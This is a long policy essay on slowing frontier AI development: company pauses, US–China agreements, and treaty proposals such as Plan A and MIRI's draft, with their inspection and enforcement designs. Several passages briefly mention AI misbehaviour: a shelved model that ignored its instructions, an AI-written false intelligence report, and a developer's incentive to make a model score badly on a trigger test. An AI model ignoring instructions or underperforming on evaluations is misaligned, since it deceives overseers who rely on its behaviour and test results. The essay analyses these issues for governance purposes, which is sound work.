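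The sequel also describes an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend the period. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 48 days later, on 9 November. A 60-day wait could therefore outlast the gap between two releases, and some models might never contribute to their successors. Researchers could still use older models in the meantime, so progress would slow by less than this suggests.

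The exemption for safety work resembles the one in the Biological Weapons Convention, because both depend on the purpose of the research. As Tech Trenches notes, Anthropic decides for itself what counts as capability research and what counts as safety research. Some work is hard to classify. For example, a better method for making a model follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful.

Embedded evaluators with full access could check how the company uses the exemption. According to thezvi, evaluators at the leading companies have had less access than employees, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Coe and Vaynman found the same obstacle to arms inspections, but here the companies had invited the evaluators themselves.

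### How competitors responded

Several competitors endorsed Amodei's first essay within days. Altman agreed that the industry had to pace frontier development, and OpenAI matched the commitment on embedded evaluators. In a longer statement reported in Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, he wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and added that pacing did not mean stopping. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing". Musk's post, "Dario is right", reported in ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), did not commit xAI to anything. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, but pointed out that Meta had delayed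 its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

Amodei and Altman differed on how much companies can do together. Competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to slow down, because the agreement can look like a cartel. Amodei therefore thinks some forms of coordination need government help. Altman replied that companies could start to reassure the public without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Both can be right, because a company can admit auditors on its own but cannot as easily promise a competitor that it will delay a product.

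Public announcements do not show that any leading competitor paused its own training to match OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days into OpenAI's September pause. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google said the last ranked first on an index of coding agents. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slowdown.

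None of this shows that any company sped up to exploit a competitor's pause. Companies finish most of the work on a model weeks or months before they release it, so Opus 5.5 would probably have appeared in September anyway. Competitors also had little time to respond, because OpenAI announced its August pause two weeks after it began, and its September pause lasted only 11 days. Their behaviour is better described as ignoring the pauses than exploiting them. A fair test would compare when each company began its largest training runs before and after a competitor paused. Companies do not publish those dates, but embedded evaluators could record them.

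On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and Brockman responded by proposing shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether competitors follow comparable standards, and that its September pause had a "real competitive cost". Three and a half years earlier, OpenAI's leaders had suggested a joint limit on capability growth. Constantin observes that this time they gave no first threshold and did not name anyone to enforce it.

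OpenAI has proposed measuring progress using perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A model with a perplexity of 10 predicts the next piece of text about as well as someone choosing among ten equally likely options, and a lower score is better. OpenAI has begun to publish its own scores, even though they are commercially sensitive. Publishing them could make the race more dangerous. In a 2013 model of an AI race by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a leader that knows it is barely ahead cuts its precautions. Competitors can also use the scores to judge how capable OpenAI's models are, but not whether OpenAI has kept to a limit.

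### What governments agreed to

Trump and Xi did not discuss AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. After a summer of incidents, people expected it to be high on the agenda when Xi came to Washington in September. Trump had nevertheless called warnings about AI safety a "hoax", according to *AI, trade, Taiwan and climate* (2026). The two leaders agreed on the incident channel and the dialogue described at the start. They also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's account in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

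On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no legal force and sets no limit on the speed of development, so Google could release its Gemini 4 models that autumn without breaking it. But almost any agreement to slow down would require outside auditors, so the accord may make a later limit easier to verify if the companies carry it out.

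Just before the Shenzhen summit, the American government tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology, a costly step that targeted China's development rather than that of American companies. After the summit, Bessent told CNBC that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). American chip companies lose sales under such rules, but American AI developers lose nothing and may find chips easier to get. Amodei wants Congress to go further and supports three bills, which thezvi lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

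These measures assume that it matters which side leads. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI so they can shape its rules. The Decoder described an earlier essay by Amodei, from June, as Cold War logic applied to AI, with democracies cutting autocracies off from supply chains. The Chinese government could reasonably conclude that the United States wants to slow only China. It would then have a reason to build its own chips faster, whatever the two leaders said about safety.

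In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Rediff quotes the Chinese news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks together. Neither account mentions an offer by Xi to limit Chinese development.

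The reported agreement on military AI concerns how armed forces use the technology. Under it, according to Bessent, AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He did not define "major", and Xinhua's statement, as reported by Rediff, mentions human control of AI only in general terms. Xi and President Joe Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A wider promise of the same kind probably requires either side to give up little for now, since commanders have their own reasons to stay in charge, and neither government could easily check whether the other kept it.

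Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin put other promises in writing that same day, signing a joint declaration on strategic stability, international security and energy, according to Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația de a participa* (2026). The understanding on military AI, by contrast, became public through Bessent's television interview.

The next opportunity is the G20 summit of large economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December. In July, sources told Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, that Trump and Xi would meet again there. Trump has since told Fox News that Xi plans to come, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), though Realitatea reports that he told journalists only that China would be represented. The main topics are cutting regulation, energy security and new technologies. Trump,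 as host, wants fewer rules, so he is unlikely to propose a limit on AI at the summit.

### Fear of China, profit and doubt about the danger

The companies that paused did so briefly and on their own, and governments agreed to talk but not to slow down. Fear of being unready for China could explain this, but so could commercial interest or disbelief in the danger. An agreement with China that included inspections might overcome the fear, but it would do little to persuade people who want the profits or think the danger is imaginary.

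Competition among American companies, not fear of China, explains why the companies' pauses were so short. If Anthropic stops while OpenAI and Google continue, the United States loses at most Anthropic's lead over the next American company. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead over another American company. By his estimate, reported by Freedom Bunker, American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and six weeks is between 12% and 23% of that. Anthropic's February policy also made pausing depend on its lead over a competitor, which could be another American company.

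Competition among American companies therefore limits what any one of them will do alone. If a law slowed them all equally, they would no longer worry about falling behind each other, and fear of China would then become the main obstacle. OpenAI made a similar argument in November, calling for shared standards so that cautious companies would not be at a competitive disadvantage (quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*).

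In one case, fear of foreign rivals may even have been a reason to pause. Anthropic delayed pretraining partly to make its weights harder to steal. Because a stolen model could immediately erase a lead of many months, a company worried about China could sensibly give up six weeks to prevent theft.

Much of the record is consistent with commercial interest. Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion in what UA.News calls the largest IPO in history, and Amodei's essay followed 11 days later. Tech Trenches notes that the products bringing in money that quarter came out on schedule, while the delayed model was one that customers had never seen. Anthropic's share price rose about 7% on the morning of the essay, but index funds had to buy the shares by the close, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay. Markets were also responding to more than the pause. Shares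 in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell the same day, according to Mynavi News, after investors noticed that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own.

The commercial explanation is weaker for Mythos, a finished model that Anthropic could have sold. Amodei, quoted by Tech Trenches, said that by holding it back for four months Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". OpenAI also gave up a launch when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but the loss of trust from releasing a product that ignored its instructions might have outweighed the earnings.

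Critics also suspect that the companies want laws to protect themselves from new competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a video start-up, argues that large laboratories can afford many lawyers and would be writing rules that shut others out. Audits and paperwork could well have that effect. But the proposed waiting period would apply only to companies at or near the frontier and would give everyone behind them a chance to catch up, so a company that wanted only to protect its lead would be unlikely to ask for it.

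Doubt about the danger best explains some of the refusals. Someone who considers the warnings a hoax has no reason to accept a limit, however well inspectors could enforce it. In the models of Roussel and colleagues, such a person sets the harm from a catastrophe, *C*, too low for a pause to be worthwhile. Trump has given both this reason and the fear of falling behind China, so we can't tell from his refusal which matters more to him, and perhaps neither would be enough alone. He also signed an accord about safety controls, which suggests that he does not dismiss the danger entirely or that he thought the accord would require little of him.

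Chinese motives are harder to judge. China trails in AI and is cut off from the best chips, so it has an obvious reason to refuse a freeze that would leave it behind, but it could also be refusing because it doubts the danger or wants the economic benefits. Xi's calls for human control are easy to make whatever the motive, so they are not evidence for one over another.

A government could find out how much of its rival's resistance comes from fear by offering a reciprocal limit, with inspections, that neither side would risk much by accepting. If the rival accepted, fear was probably a large part of the problem. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because the rival might fear the inspectors more than the race. Neither government had publicly made such an offer by early December 2026.

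## Proposed agreements that leave room for defence

Researchers have proposed several agreements to slow AI development, but neither government has offered one. The proposals differ on how far to slow it and on how to protect a country that complies if its rival does not.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026. The plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In its scenario, the United States and China sign an agreement in 2029, after alarming AI advances convince the American president that neither country can control the race alone.

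*Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor in a personal capacity, explains how each country would check on the other. Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, so inspectors from both countries would follow each new chip from the factory to a licensed customer. Investigators would trace existing chips through sales records and electricity use, and the project estimates that they could find 98.5% of them. Both countries would then move their chips to data centres that the other could audit. The monitoring equipment would take another one to two years to develop.

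Companies could keep training and selling AI below a ceiling on capability, which both governments would raise at the same rate. In 2035 the ceiling would stop at about the level of the best human experts and stay there until 2040 while AI systems worked on safety. Each side could keep strong AI for its own defence, but could not openly build anything stronger than the other was allowed.

Plan A assumes that China will hide the 1.5% of chips that investigators miss, and that the United States may do the same. The team calculates that a secret programme of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which is one reason the plan does not stretch the slowdown over 50 years. The estimate is rough, and in *Additional research for Plan A* the team admits to "substantial uncertainty" about secret projects and says its members' intuitions differ.

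Rodriguez and Cox's *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), a summary of an interview with the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, describes two ways each side could destroy the other's newest chips if the agreement collapsed. The chips could contain kill switches that the rival controls. Or each country could build its new data centres within the rival's reach, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that the rival could destroy them without attacking the country's own territory.

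### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, wants a halt that might last decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text with commentary.

One draft agreement bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no approval. Within 120 days, countries must place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the higher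 one, so a hobbyist would be unlikely to break the rules by accident.

The draft also bans research into better methods for training general-purpose AI and into more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues regret this but think it unavoidable. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a training run at the permitted limit could achieve what would take 27 times as much computation today.

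People could keep using existing models, and researchers could still develop AI for particular purposes such as medicine. The agreement's technical body could also authorise larger training runs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and other work it considered safe. The United States and China could each veto these exceptions.

Scher and colleagues think an agreement between only those two countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before somebody else caught up. Countries that stayed out would therefore be unable to buy AI chips from members and could face sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage or attack a project that was trying to build superintelligence, whether or not the host country had signed the agreement. Abecassis compares the arrangement to a defensive military coalition and points to former enemies who joined forces against an urgent common threat.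 However, those allies could usually see the threat they faced, while many officials in both countries doubt that this threat exists.

### Sabotage and hotlines

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on deterrence rather than a treaty. They argue that states will sabotage any rival that bids for AI dominance, starting with covert cyberattacks and bombing its data centres if necessary. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments make clear what they would do at each stage of escalation, build data centres far from cities, and allow some transparency into them. Countries could still compete in ordinary AI, including for their armed forces, and would cooperate to keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists.

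This strategy leaves the most room for preparedness, but it doesn't define the forbidden act precisely. A country that wanted to be safe would also have reason to hide or protect its data centres, and if it succeeded, its rival could no longer deter it.

Confidence-building measures, the least demanding of these proposals, are voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstandings, such as the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963, and a War on the Rocks article recounts that Washington used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. A channel for AI could serve the same purpose. The article also reports that a false intelligence report written by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in the spring of 2026. But a party can easily drop confidence-building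 measures, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its forces in Europe.

| | Plan A | MIRI's draft | *Superintelligence Strategy* | Confidence-building measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is limited | Capability, under a shared ceiling | Large training runs, research on stronger AI and better chips | Bids for AI dominance | Nothing |
| Defensive work still allowed | Anything that uses AI below the ceiling | Use of existing models, specialised AI, approved exceptions | Anything short of a bid for dominance | Everything |
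| How violations are found | Chip records, audits, open research | Chip registers, inspectors, interviews, whistleblowers, spies | Mainly spies | No violations to find, but a sudden silence may be a warning |
| What happens after one | The rival can destroy the newest chips | Consultation and sanctions, then sabotage or force | Sabotage, then possibly force | Officials ask for an explanation |
| Outsiders | Follow the rules as observers and share the benefits | Join, or lose access to chips and risk attack | Denied dangerous models and the chips to build them | Not part of the American-Chinese channel |

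These approaches can be combined. Scher and colleagues would begin with confidence-building measures, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, and work towards their proposed agreement from there. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib want the United States to threaten trade restrictions to secure an agreement. The Institute for Progress would prepare for an agreement now but start pacing AI development only once AI had passed a threshold.

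### Keeping a lead or offering parity

Plan A offers China a tie in the AI race. *Introducing Plan A* says China would probably accept because it shares American fears about AI and is losing the race. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that the terms most attractive to Beijing, including access to algorithms and time for Chinese companies to catch up, are the ones Washington is least likely to accept. But a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look like containment to Beijing.

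Plan A does not really answer the American half of this objection. Its designers worked hard to make China's behaviour believable, but they assumed a wise American government. They did so openly, because the plan is a recommendation and not a forecast. Even so, the assumption leaves out the unease about slowing down that Qian found in Washington.

*Total research transparency would be nice* bases its case for American acceptance of Plan A on safety. Each country could take the time it needed without worrying that the other would cut corners and race ahead. This argument is persuasive to a government that fears losing control of AI, but much less so to one that thinks the main danger is China.

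Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the deal has to be mutual. To get one, they argue, the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China's progress.

A threat of this kind could make racing less attractive to China, and could also discourage later cheating if the restrictions return after a violation. In Gan's game, a country stops gaining from cheating once it has about a 32% chance of being caught in time. If renewed restrictions cut the payoff for a country caught cheating from 1 to 0.5, a chance of about 26% would be enough (0.7/2.7). The 0.5 is only illustrative, but the example shows how trade restrictions could partly make up for weak inspection.

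The threat is also seriously weakened because the United States has already used some of its leverage by tightening restrictions in November without offering a deal. Beijing may see no difference between a threat meant to win an agreement and one meant to keep China down. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for pacing as "fearmongering". Singer attributes this partly to fierce opposition to American containment, and thinks China's position could change if its own models began to show signs of catastrophic risk. A promise to lift existing restrictions would probably do more to persuade China than a threat of new ones.

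MIRI's draft agreement offers members a little-noticed reward, since they could normally buy AI chips from one another. This would end much of the American effort to keep advanced chips from China, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement gives up the American technological lead. Inspectors would monitor how China used the chips, but if the agreement failed, China would have far more of them than it has now and, according to Gan's model, could catch up much faster.

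Parity therefore harms security as well as pride. One way to reduce that harm would be to treat capability and compute separately. Both countries could accept the same ceiling on their models' capability from the start, while the United States allowed chip sales to grow only as China built a record of compliance. China could then use equally capable models, but for some years it could do less than the United States after a breakout. It might accept a disadvantage with an end date, since Goldstein and Salib's objection is to permanent second place. The naval treaties are a warning, though, because Japan's navy never forgave the officials who had accepted a lower ratio.

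### Inspection and secrecy

Plan A would make AI research transparent, so that no company or government could secretly build on a dangerous discovery. MIRI's draft would instead ban the most dangerous research and stop people from publishing or teaching it.

A commenter on *AI 2040*, the announcement of Plan A, objected that restrictions on giant data centres could not prevent extinction while the ideas remained public. He wanted dangerous knowledge confined to vetted people who could go to prison for sharing it. Another reader replied that Plan A's designers do not claim the restrictions could prevent extinction, since they expect the treaty to fall apart eventually and want to use the time it provides. The reply is fair, but openness would still help a secret programme, which could copy every published improvement and would have to hide only its chips.

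Openness does less harm in Plan A than it would under a halt. While Plan A's ceiling is rising, the open projects have far more compute and keep improving, so a hidden project falls further behind. Under a halt, the best permitted model stops improving, and even a small secret programme could eventually pass it. This is why MIRI's proposal to halt development also bans research. Gan's shrinking response window becomes a problem for Plan A too once its pause begins in 2035.

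Inspecting chips raises the same conflict that Coe and Vaynman found in older negotiations. MIRI's draft requires each country to register the location of every covered cluster and update the list every 90 days. It also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach each site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. Scher and colleagues say that concentrating the chips makes them easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement, so a general who fears an attack would see the register as a list of targets.

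Some inspection methods would reveal less. Training a model requires chips to exchange data much faster than running one does, at least with the methods of 2025. Inspectors who confirmed that only slow cables connected the chips could therefore rule out large-scale training without seeing what the chips were running. This is similar to the missile sensor of 1987, which detected only the banned missile. But a new training method that needed less communication between chips would defeat this check, so the draft also bans research into such methods.

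For sites that matter to national security, the draft allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. Intelligence agencies would probably refuse to sign without this. But a government would also be most likely to hide a forbidden project at these sites.

Much of the monitoring equipment does not exist yet. Scher and colleagues expect reliable monitoring built into the chips to take two to five years to develop, and want inspectors stationed at data centres until then. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first monitoring hardware for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion and add at most 1% to the cost of a new data centre. If that is right, money is a smaller obstacle than secrecy. Leicht and Singer are more cautious. They call the science of verification "nascent" and note that nobody yet knows what is technically possible.

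### Exemptions for defence

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, each government judges for itself whether its work is defensive. MIRI's draft agreement gives that decision to its technical body, and either of the two main rivals can block an exemption. This stops a government from exempting its own work by calling it defensive, but it may also block some real defensive work.

Suppose American officials want to train a model to find flaws in the software that runs power stations. If the training run used more than 10²² operations, Chinese inspectors would have to approve it, and the technical body would receive all the code and have access to the data. China might well approve a model meant to stop criminals who threatened both countries, but it would have little reason to approve one meant to protect American power stations from China, and the United States would have good reason not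 to request approval.

Existing models would remain available for finding and repairing flaws, but Scher and colleagues do not think defence can replace a halt. They argue that some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, will favour the attacker, and that even where defenders eventually win, there may be a dangerous period before they catch up. This is a good argument against relying on defence alone, but a weaker one against a generous exemption, since anything that shortened the dangerous period would help.

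Plan A limits how capable a model can be but not what it is used for, so defensive work below the ceiling needs no special exemption. Officials would not have to decide whether a model that finds software flaws is defensive or offensive. But attackers would also get stronger models. In the scenario, people everywhere can use the new models, although the companies would run them in monitored data centres, where misuse is easier to stop than when anyone can download a copy.

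An agreement to limit training runs might work better if it allowed larger ones for cyber defence, provided that both countries received the resulting model at the same time and used it to repair software they both depend on. This would make both countries safer from criminals without giving either an advantage over the other. The exception would not help protect secret military networks, which each side would have to defend with the models it already had.

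### When to begin

The Institute for Progress proposes preparing first and slowing development only past a threshold, which would postpone most of these conflicts. Governments could develop inspection equipment, trace chips and strengthen their defences while companies continued their work. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a reason to prepare first. A badly run pause can use up political support and the country's lead while unused chips accumulate, leaving everyone in more danger when it ends. Its author still thinks a simple slowdown is probably better than none.

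Scher and colleagues argue against waiting. Nobody can reliably predict at what point a model will become dangerous, so a threshold may turn out to be too high. Waiting also makes inspection harder. For now, an agreement mainly has to control the training of new models. Once a model can do much of the work of AI research, inspectors must also control how people use it, which requires far more intrusive monitoring. Each year of delay adds more chips to trace, and perhaps more secret data centres.

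The threshold would not have to match the unknown point of danger. With a visible trigger, such as a score on an agreed test, each government could at least know what the other had promised to do and when, though it would still lack the certainty that helped groups cooperate in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. A company close to the trigger would have an incentive to make its model score badly, so independent evaluators like those in Amodei's proposal would have to run the test.

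Preparation is worthwhile under any of these plans because none of the inspection systems is ready. The argument for delaying limits until a threshold is reached is much weaker if AI can already automate its own development by then, because the agreement would have to start with its hardest problem.

### One violation under two designs

Suppose American intelligence officers notice that a Chinese military site uses more electricity than its declared equipment needs, but don't know that it contains 5,000 hidden H100 chips. (The countries could be reversed.) Based on the figures Scher and colleagues use for 16 chips, 5,000 could reach the banned threshold of 10²⁴ operations in a little over two days, and 100 times that amount in almost eight months.

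Under MIRI's draft, the United States reports its concern to China and the agreement's governing council. China must acknowledge this within 36 hours and explain within five days. It replies that the site runs weather forecasts for the navy. The United States then requests a challenge inspection. Inspectors would get access within 24 hours of approval, so they could be inside about six days after the complaint. The hidden chips could have passed the threshold by then, but the threshold is deliberately low, so a week's delay need not be disastrous.

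The serious problem with MIRI's draft is that it lets a suspected country block an inspection, and also block any finding that it has broken the agreement. The council begins with two members, the United States and China, and can order an inspection only if both agree. If the United States suspects China, China can refuse. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections, an inspection instead goes ahead unless three quarters of that convention's council vote to stop it.

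The United States can still act alone. The draft allows any member with credible evidence to take "protective actions", normally starting with sanctions and, if necessary, ending with an attack on the site. Members promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation. But China denies that there is anything to protect against, and the council that should judge the dispute is deadlocked. China may reasonably doubt that an American president would bomb a nuclear power's military base because of an electricity reading.

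Leaving the agreement would not help either. A country that withdraws must give a year's notice, and during that year it must hand over or destroy its own covered chips. If the United States withdrew because China cheated, and followed these rules, it would disarm itself. Scher and colleagues made withdrawal hard because they think that superintelligence built by anyone would threaten everyone. For the same reason, they offer nothing like the naval release clauses. A clause of that kind would have let the United States exceed its own limits by a stated amount until China opened the site. If they are right about the danger, exceeding the limits would add to it. But with no response available between sanctions and sabotage, a country that keeps to the agreement may do very little about another's cheating.

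Plan A gives the United States more time. Suppose China hid the chips before it signed the agreement, and the officers notice the site in 2036, seven years after the agreement. AI chips typically last a few years, so many would be obsolete or broken, and inspectors at the factories would make them hard to replace. The open projects would have far more compute than the hidden site. If the project's estimates are right, the United States could spend months checking sales records and questioning Chinese officials without losing its ability to respond.

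Plan A works less well if China still refuses to explain. The United States could use the kill switches, but they would destroy China's declared chips and leave the hidden ones untouched. If China had hidden 1.5 chips for every 98.5 it declared, and the switches destroyed nine tenths of the declared ones, the hidden share of China's chips would rise from 1.5% to about 13%. China could also destroy American chips in return, reducing the American advantage that had made China's secret programme harmless.

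The switches create a new danger if one side can use them faster than the other can reply, because each would then have a reason to strike first in a crisis. Someone who hacked the system could also set off an exchange of strikes. In the plan's scenario, AI systems can do most office work by 2036, so destroying a rival's data centres would be bloodless but would wreck much of its economy. Retaliation would do the same to the side that started it.

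A government might therefore hesitate to use the switches over 5,000 chips, just as it would hesitate to bomb the base. Switches that could turn off a few data centres for a week would give it a threat small enough to carry out.
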